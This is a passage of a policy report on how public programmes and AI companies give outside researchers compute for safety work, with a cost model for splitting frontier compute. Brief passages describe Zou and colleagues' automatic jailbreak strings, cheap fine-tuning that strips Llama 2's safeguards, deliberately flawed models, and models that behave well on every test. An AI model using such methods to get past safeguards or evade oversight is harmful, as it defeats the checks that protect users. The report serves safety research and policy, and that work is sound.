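Some tests are impossible under any of these schemes. Anthropic's safety grants cover only its standard public models and don't include fine-tuning, so grantees can't use them to test whether further training would remove a model's safeguards. Anthropic also limits biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, because its newer Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. An outsider can check how reliably Fable refuses, but not how much dangerous help it would give if the block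 failed. Anthropic is working with the US government to give some life scientists access to Mythos, another class of powerful models. A similar arrangement could work for outside safety testers.

The companies have good reasons for some of these limits. Anyone can claim to be a safety researcher, and a criminal could steal an exempt account. Anthropic says it couldn't sustain a free programme of this size if it offered exemptions. Properly checking thousands of applicants a month could easily cost more than the $1,000 each winner receives.

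OpenAI also argues that the benefits of frontier AI shouldn't be "concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs", and has committed more than $250 million to outside science through 2027. Many scientists will get tools they couldn't otherwise afford. The companies also gain future customers. Anthropic's free seats, for example, renew at the normal price unless the lab cancels. This commercial motive helps explain why the free seats go to scientists in general while the safety grants remain small.

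### Protection for good-faith testers

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other researchers proposed a legal and technical "safe harbor" for people who test AI systems in good faith.

Under the legal part, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting a serious flaw privately before publishing it. Many software companies already make this promise to people who look for security flaws in their products. In 2022 the US Justice Department also told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law.

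The technical part would protect researchers' accounts, since a company that promises not to sue can still close them. Longpre and his colleagues suggested that companies could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, help decide who gets protected access, or at least give suspended researchers a fair and transparent appeal.

The main objection to exempting researchers is that criminals would pose as them. This is a strong argument against exempting everyone who asks, but a weaker one against exempting people an independent body has checked. The body could verify their identity, approve a written plan, and limit the exemption to particular models and kinds of request. The company could still monitor the account and stop anything outside the plan. Anthropic already labels the accounts of exempt researchers, so such exemptions are technically feasible.

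For research on misuse, this kind of permission would probably be worth more than another $1,000 of credits. But someone would have to pay for the checks, and the companies would have to accept decisions they didn't make. They may also worry about liability if a protected tester causes harm. A small trial would be a sensible start, perhaps with 50 research groups vetted by a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It would show how many applicants are genuine and how much the vetting costs.

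## Compute set aside for safety research

Most of the programmes described so far treat safety research as one subject among many, if they mention it at all. A few reserve compute for it or for closely related work. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, runs a free GPU cluster. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers examine large open-weight models over the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which combines grants with cloud credits. All three are small compared with the national programmes. The AI companies have far more compute, and some have made promises about how much of it they will use for safety.

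### What different experiments need

Testing how a closed model behaves requires API credits but no GPUs. The cost depends on how long each test is and how rare the behaviour is. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 2% of runs and a new one in 1%. A team would need about 2,300 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would cost $46 if each run were a short question costing one cent, and $92,000 if each run were a $20 agent task like the one in the previous section.

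Studying a model's internals requires open weights and enough GPU memory to hold them. It can take fairly few GPU-hours, because researchers often only have to run the model, not train it. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a small European service for this work that was open to 16 researchers for about six weeks. The service had eight GPUs, so the group could have used at most 8,600 GPU-hours, an average of 540 each. But a model with 70 billion weights took up five of the GPUs, leaving three for other models.

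Some researchers train flawed models on purpose, to check whether a test finds the flaw or a treatment removes it. Pranav Gade and colleagues showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to make Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, refuse less than 1% of harmful requests, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster*. At $2 per GPU-hour, $300 buys 150 hours. But a convincing study of treatments needs many such models. For example, testing four treatments on each of five flaws, with five repeats of each combination, requires 100 training runs, or 15,000 GPU-hours if each takes 150 hours.

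### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened its cluster in February 2023. Its page for applicants lists 256 A100s, but its technical documentation lists ten servers with eight A100s each, or 80 in total. The smaller figure is more detailed and probably more recent. Eighty A100s provide about as much compute as 27 H100s, or half a percent of Isambard-AI.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) approves specific projects rather than general requests for GPU time. An approved team has no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours, according to the *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies*. The lead researcher can add up to four collaborators without asking. Access lasts until one of three reviews held each year, timed to follow the deadlines of the main machine learning conferences. Teams must report their progress at each review, and CAIS considers what they have produced when deciding whether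 to renew. Jobs can run for at most 48 hours without special permission, and the scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs, so the cluster suits many small experiments better than one big training run.

CAIS also excludes work that improves a model's general capabilities, even if the model becomes safer as a result. This rule stops people from getting free compute for ordinary AI research by calling it safety research. It must sometimes be hard to apply, since a method that makes a model more honest may also make it more useful. None of the national programmes has a similar rule.

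The Center for AI Safety (2024) reports that about 350 researchers had used the cluster by the end of 2024, producing 109 papers with more than 4,000 citations. If the cluster had 256 A100s running nonstop until then, each paper used an average of about 39,000 A100-hours, equivalent to 13,000 H100-hours, or $26,000 at $2 per H100-hour. The true average is probably lower, because no cluster is busy all the time. An award of 50,000 GPU-hours, common in the national programmes, could therefore support several safety papers.

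Some of the papers have been influential. Andy Zou and colleagues found an automatic way to get past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. They used open-weight models to search for strings of text that made a model comply with harmful requests, and many of these strings also worked on closed models. GPU time can therefore help outsiders learn about a model whose weights they can't see. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that uses a model's answers to a fixed set of unrelated questions, asked after a suspected lie, to predict whether it lied. Another project, a broad test of the trustworthiness of GPT models, won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

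CAIS now accepts new outside applications to use the cluster only from researchers who already have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

### Looking inside large models remotely

Many researchers can't load a large model at all, and NDIF solves that problem. Northeastern University in Boston develops it with a $9 million grant from NSF, and it runs on the Delta supercomputer in Illinois. The main model it advertises is Llama 3.1 405B, which is too large for a standard server of eight H100s. NDIF's *The Fabric* lists Nvidia's H200 among its chips, and eight H200s have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the model.

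Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain how an experiment works:

1. The researcher writes Python code with NDIF's free software, NNsight. The code states which of the model's intermediate numbers to read and which to change.
2. NNsight turns the code into an "intervention graph", a small file that describes the experiment, and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF inserts the researcher's steps between the model's own steps and runs everything on a copy of the model that is already in memory.
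4. NDIF sends back only the results that the researcher asked to save.

One example uses a small Llama model and the prompt "The truth is the". The code sets three of the model's internal numbers to 10 partway through the calculation, and the model then continues with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". An experiment like this is evidence that those numbers affect the answer, which a researcher couldn't learn from the model's replies alone.

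NDIF saves a lot of hardware by letting researchers share one loaded copy of a model, and a request may take less than a second. On an ordinary supercomputer, ten researchers studying Llama 3.1 405B at the same time would each load their own copy, using about eight terabytes of GPU memory in total.

Anyone in research or education who has an American affiliation or collaborator can create an NDIF account, without having to compete for time by submitting a project proposal. Its Workbench web tool lets people run experiments without writing code. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* reports more than 100 universities and labs, and more than 1,000 research citations. The citations are weak evidence of the shared machines' value, because people anywhere can use NNsight on their own hardware.

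Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that researchers need a service like this because they mostly study weak models. The team looked at 184 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Of those published since February 2023, 61% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then. Lack of hardware probably explains part of this gap, but small models are also easier to understand, and a researcher developing a new method may sensibly start with one.

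NDIF has a similar gap. The largest model listed on its home page, Llama 3.1 405B, came out in July 2024. Users can request other open-weight models, but the newest ones must also fit in NDIF's memory.

The European pilot shows that there is demand outside the United States and that the engineering can be difficult. It drew 29 applications, and the organisers chose 16 researchers from seven countries based on their expertise and whether the hardware could run their experiments. The researchers rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, and by the last week they were sending it more than 700 requests on the busiest day. However, the models sometimes froze or crashed. They also couldn't share a GPU, so GPT-2 small, which needs about a quarter of a gigabyte of memory, occupied an entire 48-gigabyte GPU.

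Heithoff and colleagues also tried to run the service on a university supercomputer with eight AMD chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory. The chips worked after small changes to the code. The supercomputer's fixed time slots for jobs were a bigger problem, because a shared model has to stay loaded so that people can use it at any time. EuroHPC's machines have more than enough chips for a European NDIF, but EuroHPC would need to keep at least one server running outside the normal queue. This would be a cheap way for the EU to support safety research.

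### Grants with compute attached

The Alignment Project pays for alignment researchers' time as well as their compute. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The project started in July 2025 with more than £15 million, including up to £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). New partners then brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

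Academics, startups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply, which makes this the most open of the three programmes and far more open than national schemes that require a local institution. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes two stages. Applicants first sent in a short proposal, and the institute judged whether it was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor" before an independent panel assessed them. The institute decides how much cash and how many credits to offer each project based on the project's needs.

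The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7% of all applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

An equal split of the £5 million in Amazon credits would give each project about £83,000, enough for 55,000 GPU-hours at £1.50 each, though Amazon's prices may well be higher. The projects are so different that an equal split would make little sense. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are using economic theory to study rules and incentives for AI systems, which shouldn't take much compute. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford need to test their training method, whose results should be easier to predict, at a meaningful scale. LawZero, a nonprofit founded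 by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system that proposes hypotheses and checks them without pursuing goals of its own.

It's too early to judge the results, since most projects last between six months and two years. The institute pays grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. This protects public money but could be hard on a small nonprofit that has to pay salaries before the grant arrives.

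Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon are partners, and each funder may score applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore avoid funding research that might embarrass it, although other funders could still pay for that work.

The UK AI Security Institute originally said that a second round would open in the summer. It now says on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers outside government can't count on the programme continuing, whereas the institute's own staff have substantial computing resources and priority access to leading models.

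### Is compute what holds safety research back?

There seems to be no representative survey of safety researchers that compares compute with their other needs. The closest is a 2023 survey of labs that used the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster. The center reports that 70% of respondents said their project wouldn't have been possible in its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it significantly sped up their research. These labs had applied for free GPUs because they needed them, so they can't represent the whole field. The labs in the 70% might also have learned nearly as much from a smaller project without the cluster.

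The general survey of AI researchers by Gelles and colleagues found that skilled people mattered more than compute, but it dates from 2022, before AI agents could do some of the work.

AI agents matter for access to compute because they turn money into research much more directly than before. A human researcher may have time to try a few ideas a month, while agents can try a new idea whenever there is compute to run them and to train the model they are working on. An academic cluster can easily train that model if it is small, but running the agents also takes a lot of inference.

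Few outsiders could pay for much of this. In the figures given earlier, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, about as much as the average Alignment Project grant if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects. A group of five would need $3 million a year before salaries. If AI agents come to do most safety research, a group's inference budget may determine how much it can do. Groups given only GPU-hours could use them to run open-weight models as agents, but these models are some months behind the best closed ones.

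More compute for agents wouldn't necessarily solve the harder parts of alignment. Once people have defined a failure and can measure it, they can fairly easily tell which ideas work. But a dangerous model might behave well on every available test, and someone would then have to decide which evidence to trust.

A lab that gives its agents ten times as much compute may get ten times as many results without knowing which matter. Experienced researchers would become more valuable because they would be needed to choose the questions and check the answers.

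Outsiders also can't buy access to a model that a company hasn't released. The leading companies have stronger models internally than the ones they sell, and failures in those stronger models are the most worth finding early. Even with released models, outside testers face limits that more credits wouldn't remove. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that testers often can't verify which version of a model they are using, or whether it behaves the same way for ordinary customers. Open weights solve these problems, but developers often keep the training data and the details of later training private, so researchers can see that a model has a flaw without being able to find out where it came from.

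Compute is probably the main limit for groups that want to train many flawed models, study the largest open-weight models or use agents heavily. It hardly matters for a theorist, and it is much less useful than permission for someone who wants to test an unreleased model. Of the three programmes, only the Alignment Project can pay for people and expert advice as well as compute. None of them offers outsiders regular access to unreleased models.

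### What companies have promised

The best-known promise is OpenAI's. In July 2023 it promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years, to aligning "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. A new team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever would do the work.

The commitment was smaller than it sounded, because "to date" fixed the amount at 2023 levels. If a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as the performance of leading AI supercomputers has, it has 39 times as much after four years. Twenty percent of the 2023 amount is then about 0.5% of the total.

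OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. OpenAI continued safety research in other teams, but it doesn't seem to have published how much of the promised compute it used.

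The promise had no yearly schedule, outside auditor or penalty. A better one would state a share of current compute, define what counts as safety research and let an outsider check the records. Even a modest share would be much larger than the programmes above. One percent of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using in December 2025 would be 17,400, about 640 times the size of the CAIS cluster.

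Other proposals go further. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). A company could spend that money largely on staff, so the proposal would not guarantee safety research a similar share of compute. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, along with a monthly limit on risk.

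### Who should give up the compute?

A frontier developer could get extra compute for safety by taking it from its customers, who would get less use of its models, or from capability research, which makes the models more powerful. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, finds that slowing capability research isn't always the cheaper way to reduce risk, even though it sounds like the safer choice.

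His model follows one company through an 18-month "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. The company's total compute doubles every six months. It initially gives 50% to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its models improve at a speed of

φ × √(x × K),

where K is the company's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ measures how much the current model speeds up that research. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress by about 29%, not by half.

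In this model, a catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up every month that a capable model is in use, and part comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both parts from then on. A regulator tries to minimise the total risk, but limits how much service customers can lose and lets no advance in capability arrive more than 12 months late.

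If the compute for safety research comes from the share used to serve customers, each new model still arrives on time. If it comes from capability research, new models arrive later. This gives safety researchers more time to learn before each advance, but it also exposes people to the monthly risk of existing models for longer. Customers lose out too, because they wait longer for better models.

Customers also have to wait longer for the compute that becomes free when capability research ends. Whether capability research should contribute to the safety compute depends on how much of that freed compute customers can use. If they can use all of it, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so any delay is a large loss, and taking the safety compute from customers now is a smaller one. If they can use none of it, perhaps because the data centres are unsuitable, their share stays at 45%. They then lose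 little from a delay, and capability research should contribute too. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after the takeoff period.

In the main version of the model, customers give up services worth about two months of the takeoff period, and the company spends more of the extra safety compute early, when the resulting knowledge can protect against more of the remaining risk. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower the final probabilities by less than one percentage point. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the model doesn't predict how likely a catastrophe is.

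This answer can easily change with the size of the increase and the starting split. The more compute customers have already given up, the more they need what is left, so a very large increase in safety compute should come partly from capability research. Gan calculates that capability research becomes the better source if it uses more than about 64% of a company's compute, even if customers could use all the compute freed by cutting it. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If most of that was capability research, the company should slow that research down. But the 73% may also include safety research and other internal work, so the accounts don't show whether it should.

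The model also assumes that the company's choices stop creating danger once the takeoff period ends. This makes finishing quickly look better than it would if very capable models remained hard to control. It also assumes that compute reliably produces useful safety knowledge, which is doubtful when it can be hard to tell which results matter.

A regulator would also have trouble enforcing such a split. Cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but the same training run can serve both safety and capability research. CAIS deals with this by reading every proposal before granting access. That works for 63 projects, but a company may run thousands of experiments and has a commercial reason to label as many of them as possible as safety research.

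## How the programmes compare

The programmes give out very different amounts of compute, and the ones that reserve it for safety research are among the smallest.

| Programme | Who owns the compute | Capacity | Largest ordinary award | Price to user | Who decides | Wait | Priority for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Mostly universities, with federal money | About 3,500 GPUs, 1,360 of them H100-class | No fixed limit; one model request is for 50,000 GPU-hours | Free | Reviewers, then a committee of providers | Up to three months; two weeks for Start-Up awards | Top priority in 2024, but not since |
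| AIRR (Britain) | Two universities, with government money | At most 11,600 H100-equivalents | 1.4 million GPU-hours | Free, but companies must fund part of the project | Staff for small awards; peer review for large ones | One to two months for small awards | None |
| Sovereign AI (Britain) | Same machines as AIRR | Part of AIRR | 1 million GPU-hours | Free | A government investment fund | Not published | One of five preferred sectors |
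| AI Factories (EU) | EuroHPC and host countries | JUPITER alone has 24,000 H100-equivalents | 2.4 million GPU-hours | Free for small companies and researchers | Staff for small awards; experts for large ones | Two to four working days for small awards | None |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 15 private companies | 38,231 GPUs | No published limit; the average is 39,000 GPU-hours | About $1 per H100-hour | Automatic below 5,000 hours; a committee above | Two to six weeks | None |
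| Shenzhen vouchers (China) | Data centres that rent out compute | No fixed total | ¥10 million | At least 40% of the bill | City government | Not published | None known |
| OpenAI researcher credits | OpenAI | Not published | $1,000 | Free | OpenAI | One to four months or more | Safety topics |
| Anthropic researcher credits | Anthropic | Not published | $1,000, rarely more | Free | Anthropic | Monthly reviews | Safety only |
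| CAIS cluster | Center for AI Safety | About 27 H100-equivalents | No limit for an approved project | Free | CAIS | Not published | Safety only |
| NDIF | A US supercomputing centre | Part of the Delta supercomputer | Shared use, no fixed award | Free | No selection; needs a US link | No proposal needed | Built for studying models' internals |
| Alignment Project | Amazon | Up to £5 million of credits | About £83,000 of credits on average | Free | AI Security Institute and a panel | Closed | Safety only |

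The waiting times don't include the weeks that applicants spend writing proposals. ICAIN, the Swiss-led network, can't be compared in this way because it doesn't seem to publish its capacity or the size of its awards.

### What an allocation can do

Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so any comparison with those runs needs an assumption. A three-month run on a tenth of OpenAI's December 2025 compute would take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest runs of late 2026 may well be bigger.

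The largest private data centre is Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts of computing equipment in Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate. That is roughly 95 times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn. If Colossus 2 held only H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each, it would have about 675,000. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so Colossus 2 is probably faster than the times below suggest.

| GPU-hours | FLOP | Share of the assumed frontier run | Time on all of Colossus 2 | What a user could do |
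|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (EU Playground) | 7 × 10²¹ | 1/70,000 | 27 seconds | Run a large open-weight model on eight GPUs for 26 days, or fine-tune about 30 small ones |
| 10,000 (UK Gateway) | 1.4 × 10²² | 1/35,000 | 53 seconds | Train Pythia-6.9B once |
| 50,000 (EU Fast Lane) | 7 × 10²² | 1/7,000 | 4 minutes | Train a model with 7 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens |
| 1 million (Sovereign AI) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1/350 | 1.5 hours | Train a model with 30 billion weights on almost 8 trillion tokens |
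| 2.4 million (EU Large Scale) | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1/145 | 3.6 hours | Train a model with 70 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens |

The European limits come from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by IT4I, the Czech national supercomputing centre. The same limits provide about a third as much compute on a machine with A100s. The last column also assumes that the team gets everything right first time, but most teams need a large part of their hours for experiments and failed runs.

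A few thousand GPU-hours are enough to evaluate an open-weight model or fine-tune a small one. Fifty thousand are enough to pre-train a small model, which means training it from scratch on a large body of text. A million or more are enough to pre-train a medium-sized one. None of these awards is nearly large enough to pre-train a frontier model.

Governments have made larger awards to a few projects. EUROPA's prize in the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge provides roughly 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. BharatGen's award in India would provide about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the assumed frontier run, if all its GPUs were H100s and ran continuously.

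### Four ways of choosing users

**Peer review** is the usual method for large allocations, and it lets experts judge whether the research is worth doing. But it favours people whose institutions can help them write proposals. Allen and Taufer point out that the overheads universities receive with grants don't pay for work on unsuccessful bids. Short deadlines can add to the advantage. The US Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for AI in science in March 2026, with a first deadline about six weeks later. A university with established teams and grant-writing staff can respond in that time much more easily than a small college can.

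Peer review is also expensive for small awards. Suppose one applicant in five wins 10,000 GPU-hours, worth $20,000 at $2 an hour, and every applicant spends a week on the proposal. If a week of an applicant's time is worth $2,000, the five proposals written for each $20,000 award cost $10,000, not counting the cost of reviewing them.

ACCESS, the NSF programme that shares some of NAIRR's machines, approves small requests quickly and keeps competitive review for large ones. It has served more than 2,000 institutions, according to Allen and Taufer. They also found that R1 universities dominate the national systems, but their data cover 2014 to 2023 and ACCESS only started in 2022, so the finding isn't a fair test of quick approval. NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, and whatever replaces it should keep quick approval for small requests.

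EuroHPC gives out its smaller awards **first come, first served**. Staff check that the applicant is eligible and that the project will run on the machine, but they don't rank proposals. The check takes at most two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access*. This suits people who are ready to start, and they don't need a famous university or a long publication record. However, a popular programme turns into a race, as FFplus did when it received 250 proposals in less than a day. A Playground award is fixed at 5,000 GPU-hours, so a weak project wastes only about $10,000 of compute.

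Britain's Gateway route avoids a race to apply first by considering applications in batches every two weeks. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a member of staff gives each proposal a light review. UKRI then uses the same kind of tiers and lottery as its larger calls, but gives priority to people who haven't used AIRR before. Successful applicants should get access about a month after applying. Anyone who has used more than 90% of an award can ask for another 50%, so extra compute goes to people who have shown they need it. For small awards, this seems the best of the systems described so far.

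**Investment committees** choose companies they expect to grow. The UK government compares Sovereign AI to a "top-tier VC [venture capital] firm". One of its first choices was Cosine, which builds models and coding agents for defence, national security and regulated industries, according to Computer Weekly. A committee like this can weigh national importance as well as technical quality, and make large awards to a few companies. But it has little reason to choose a nonprofit that checks other companies' models, however good the nonprofit's work is.

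Being chosen by an investor can also help a startup in other programmes. EuroHPC lets startups that have won an EIC Accelerator challenge, an EU competition for startup funding, skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue. This saves time, but it gives a further advantage to companies that have already won funding.

India's government picked its national model builders in a similar way, and BharatGen may account for three quarters of the compute subsidy. A government could fund a very large model only by concentrating compute like this, but a bad choice wastes far more compute than a bad Playground award.

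**Price** favours people with money, but it also discourages users from asking for more than they need, which free programmes struggle to do. British startups asked for 67 million free GPU-hours in three months, while India's scheme, which charges about a dollar per H100-hour, had no users for more than 60% of the GPUs providers had committed. Bureaucracy and the mix of chips also kept people away in India, so price doesn't explain the whole difference. Charging makes more sense for startups with revenue than for graduate students, who usually can't pay.

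None of these methods favours safety research unless the programme tells its selectors to look for it. A separate budget for safety research would be the simplest solution, because safety researchers would then compete with each other rather than with people designing drugs or fusion reactors. Within that budget, a programme could use a short form and a lottery for small awards, and expert review for large ones.

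### What the programmes check

Identity checks are common but fairly shallow. NAIRR and AIRR both ask for institutional email addresses and the names of everyone on the team. UKRI doesn't accept Gmail addresses or shared company accounts, and India makes users log in through a government identity service. These rules would make it hard for a stranger to invent a research group, but they don't prevent a real team member from passing on a password.

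Most programmes base eligibility on where an organisation is located, not on its staff's nationality. The exceptions are a few NAIRR machines that only US citizens can use. Britain's "trusted research" rules also cover international collaborators. Location rules are easy to apply, but a hostile government could get around them by using a local company.

How closely a programme examines a project's purpose depends mostly on the project's size. EuroHPC asks for only a brief application for Playground, and India approves small requests automatically. Startups that want AIRR time through Sovereign AI first send a project outline and then go through UKRI's onboarding and compliance process, according to 150sec, a news site that covers startups.

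This makes sense for avoiding waste but much less for avoiding misuse. Removing most of Llama 2's safeguards took only about 150 GPU-hours, which cost a few hundred dollars. A Playground award provides more than thirty times as many GPU-hours.

"Dual-use" can mean that a technology has military as well as civilian uses, or that research meant to help people could also help someone harm them. Britain welcomes military uses, and Gateway lists defence among the sectors it is particularly keen to support. Gateway's three assessment questions cover whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and how it supports government policy. None of them is about possible harm. UKRI collects compliance information separately, and assessors don't score it.

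Once a project starts, the published rules are mostly about whether the team is making progress. CAIS reviews its users three times a year, and EuroHPC asks for a final report. The host of a GPU cluster can easily see that a job is using eight chips, but not what it is using them for. Companies that sell API access can see much more, because every prompt and reply passes through their systems.

All these providers can cut off a user who worries them. UKRI can pause a project, India can withdraw its subsidy, and OpenAI and Anthropic can suspend an account. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues for judging shared AI resources by principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lasting fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. These include monitoring by people who answer to the users, penalties that fit the offence, and a quick, cheap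 way to settle disputes.

Compute programmes could respond to a missed report with a warning, to a breach of the terms with a smaller allocation, and to a dangerous project with immediate suspension. Their public rules seem to describe little between a reminder and loss of access. Deciding appeals within a few days would also matter a lot to a researcher with a three-month allocation, who could otherwise lose most of it to a false alarm.

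### Compute providers as intermediaries for regulators

A government that sets rules for very large training runs needs a way to find out about them, and may not want to rely on developers' reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers help, much as banks help governments detect money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell the government and, in some cases, cut off any who break the rules.

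For a large training run, the system could work like this:

1. The provider checks who the customer is and who ultimately owns the company. A customer who wants enough chips to train a frontier model would get a more thorough check.
2. It works out how much compute the customer has used from the number and type of chips and the hours on the bill.
3. It uses the size of the job, its power consumption and the traffic between its servers to estimate whether the customer is training a model or running one.
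4. If the job passes a legal threshold, the provider reports it, or checks that the developer has done so.
5. If the developer has broken the rules, the government can tell the provider to stop the service.

Most of this is technically feasible, because providers already collect much of the information to bill customers and keep their machines running. Customers can't easily fake the number of chips they rent. They could disguise a training run, but this would probably make it slower, and a 20% slowdown on a $300 million run would cost $60 million.

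The US started to build such a system under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Privacy limits what providers can check. They can't normally inspect a customer's code or data, so they can't tell what data a model is learning from or whether the developer has run a particular safety test. Few companies would use a cloud provider that did inspect them. Heim and colleagues hope that trusted execution environments, which hide data even from a machine's operator, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Even the records that providers already hold could reveal a company's plans if they leaked.

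A more basic problem is that harmful and harmless work can look identical. Suppose a provider sees someone fine-tune an open-weight model on eight GPUs for 19 hours. The user might be removing the model's safeguards to write malware, removing them to test a defence, or teaching the model Welsh. Measuring the job more precisely wouldn't help much, because the difference is what the user intends to do with the result.

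*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends excluding small-scale compute from such controls, to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary users. It acknowledges that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and that other policies would have to deal with those.

The proposal would therefore have little effect on the users of public programmes. Even the EU's largest ordinary award is only about a third of the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and spread over a year it would occupy 274 GPUs. The most important customers for this proposal are frontier developers, some of which own their data centres. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover those too, but a company reporting on itself is much less independent than an outside provider. Developers could also move their runs to countries with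 weaker rules.

Because public programmes give compute away, they can ask applicants how they plan to use it and refuse those who won't explain, which is simpler than monitoring. A commercial cloud company that required a three-page proposal would lose most of its customers.

### Should public compute come with safety conditions?

US housing grants show what can happen when a funder sets no conditions. The US housing department gave local housing officials money for security cameras to reduce crime, and some officials used facial recognition to monitor tenants and find reasons to evict them. They had broken no rules, and although the department banned automated surveillance in later grants, it couldn't do much about the earlier ones.

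In *One Bad NOFO*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) study how US agencies use grants to govern AI. They collected 40,514 notices of funding opportunities from 2009 to 2024, searched them for terms such as "machine learning", and read the 633 that matched. Of these, 407 funded AI work or encouraged applicants to use AI. Only nine of the 407, about 2%, had review criteria or restrictions specifically about AI.

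Those nine programmes set different kinds of conditions. An Energy Department programme asked applicants to describe their AI methods and name the people responsible. A Justice Department programme on human trafficking required winners to hand over their prototypes for outside auditing. In a programme on water pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning.

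The 2% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because many of the 407 notices, including more than a hundred for education and training, didn't need special conditions. The study also left out defence agencies and didn't count general rules, such as those on handling data, unless the notice applied them to AI. Notices from NSF and the National Institutes of Health weren't in the dataset, so the study provides no direct evidence about NAIRR. But 25 notices involved sensitive areas such as policing, education and health, and Bateyko and Levy found that agencies were mostly silent about AI even in those notices.

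White House policy was part of the reason. In 2024 the Biden administration introduced risk-management rules for federal agencies' own use of AI but exempted grants, and the Trump administration's replacement rules don't cover grants either. The Biden administration's biosecurity policy did apply controls to grants, so conditions on publicly funded research are not new, but the government chose not to use them for AI.

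The best argument against conditions is that they take time to meet, and small institutions have the least time to spare. Funders also need people who understand the risks. In one notice, the State Department ruled out AI projects partly because it had no expert to evaluate them. A badly written condition could also stop useful safety research. A ban on training harmful models, for example, would stop researchers from training flawed models on purpose.

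Conditions should therefore depend mainly on what a project will produce. A team that trains a translation model should need to do little more than identify itself. A team that plans to release a capable new model could be required to test it for dangerous abilities first and publish the results. A team that deliberately makes a harmful model could be required to explain how it will keep the weights secure. NAIRR would also need an exception to its rule that results must be open, since some methods would be dangerous to publish.

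Stinckwich and colleagues make a similar proposal for AI systems that serve as digital public goods. They want tiered access to public compute that puts public-interest uses first, with clear eligibility rules, independent review and contractual safeguards. They also want public bodies to collect evidence about each system before and during its use, including any harm it has caused. Programmes should set such conditions before they invite applications, because funders can rarely add rules once a project has begun.

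### How the programmes measure success

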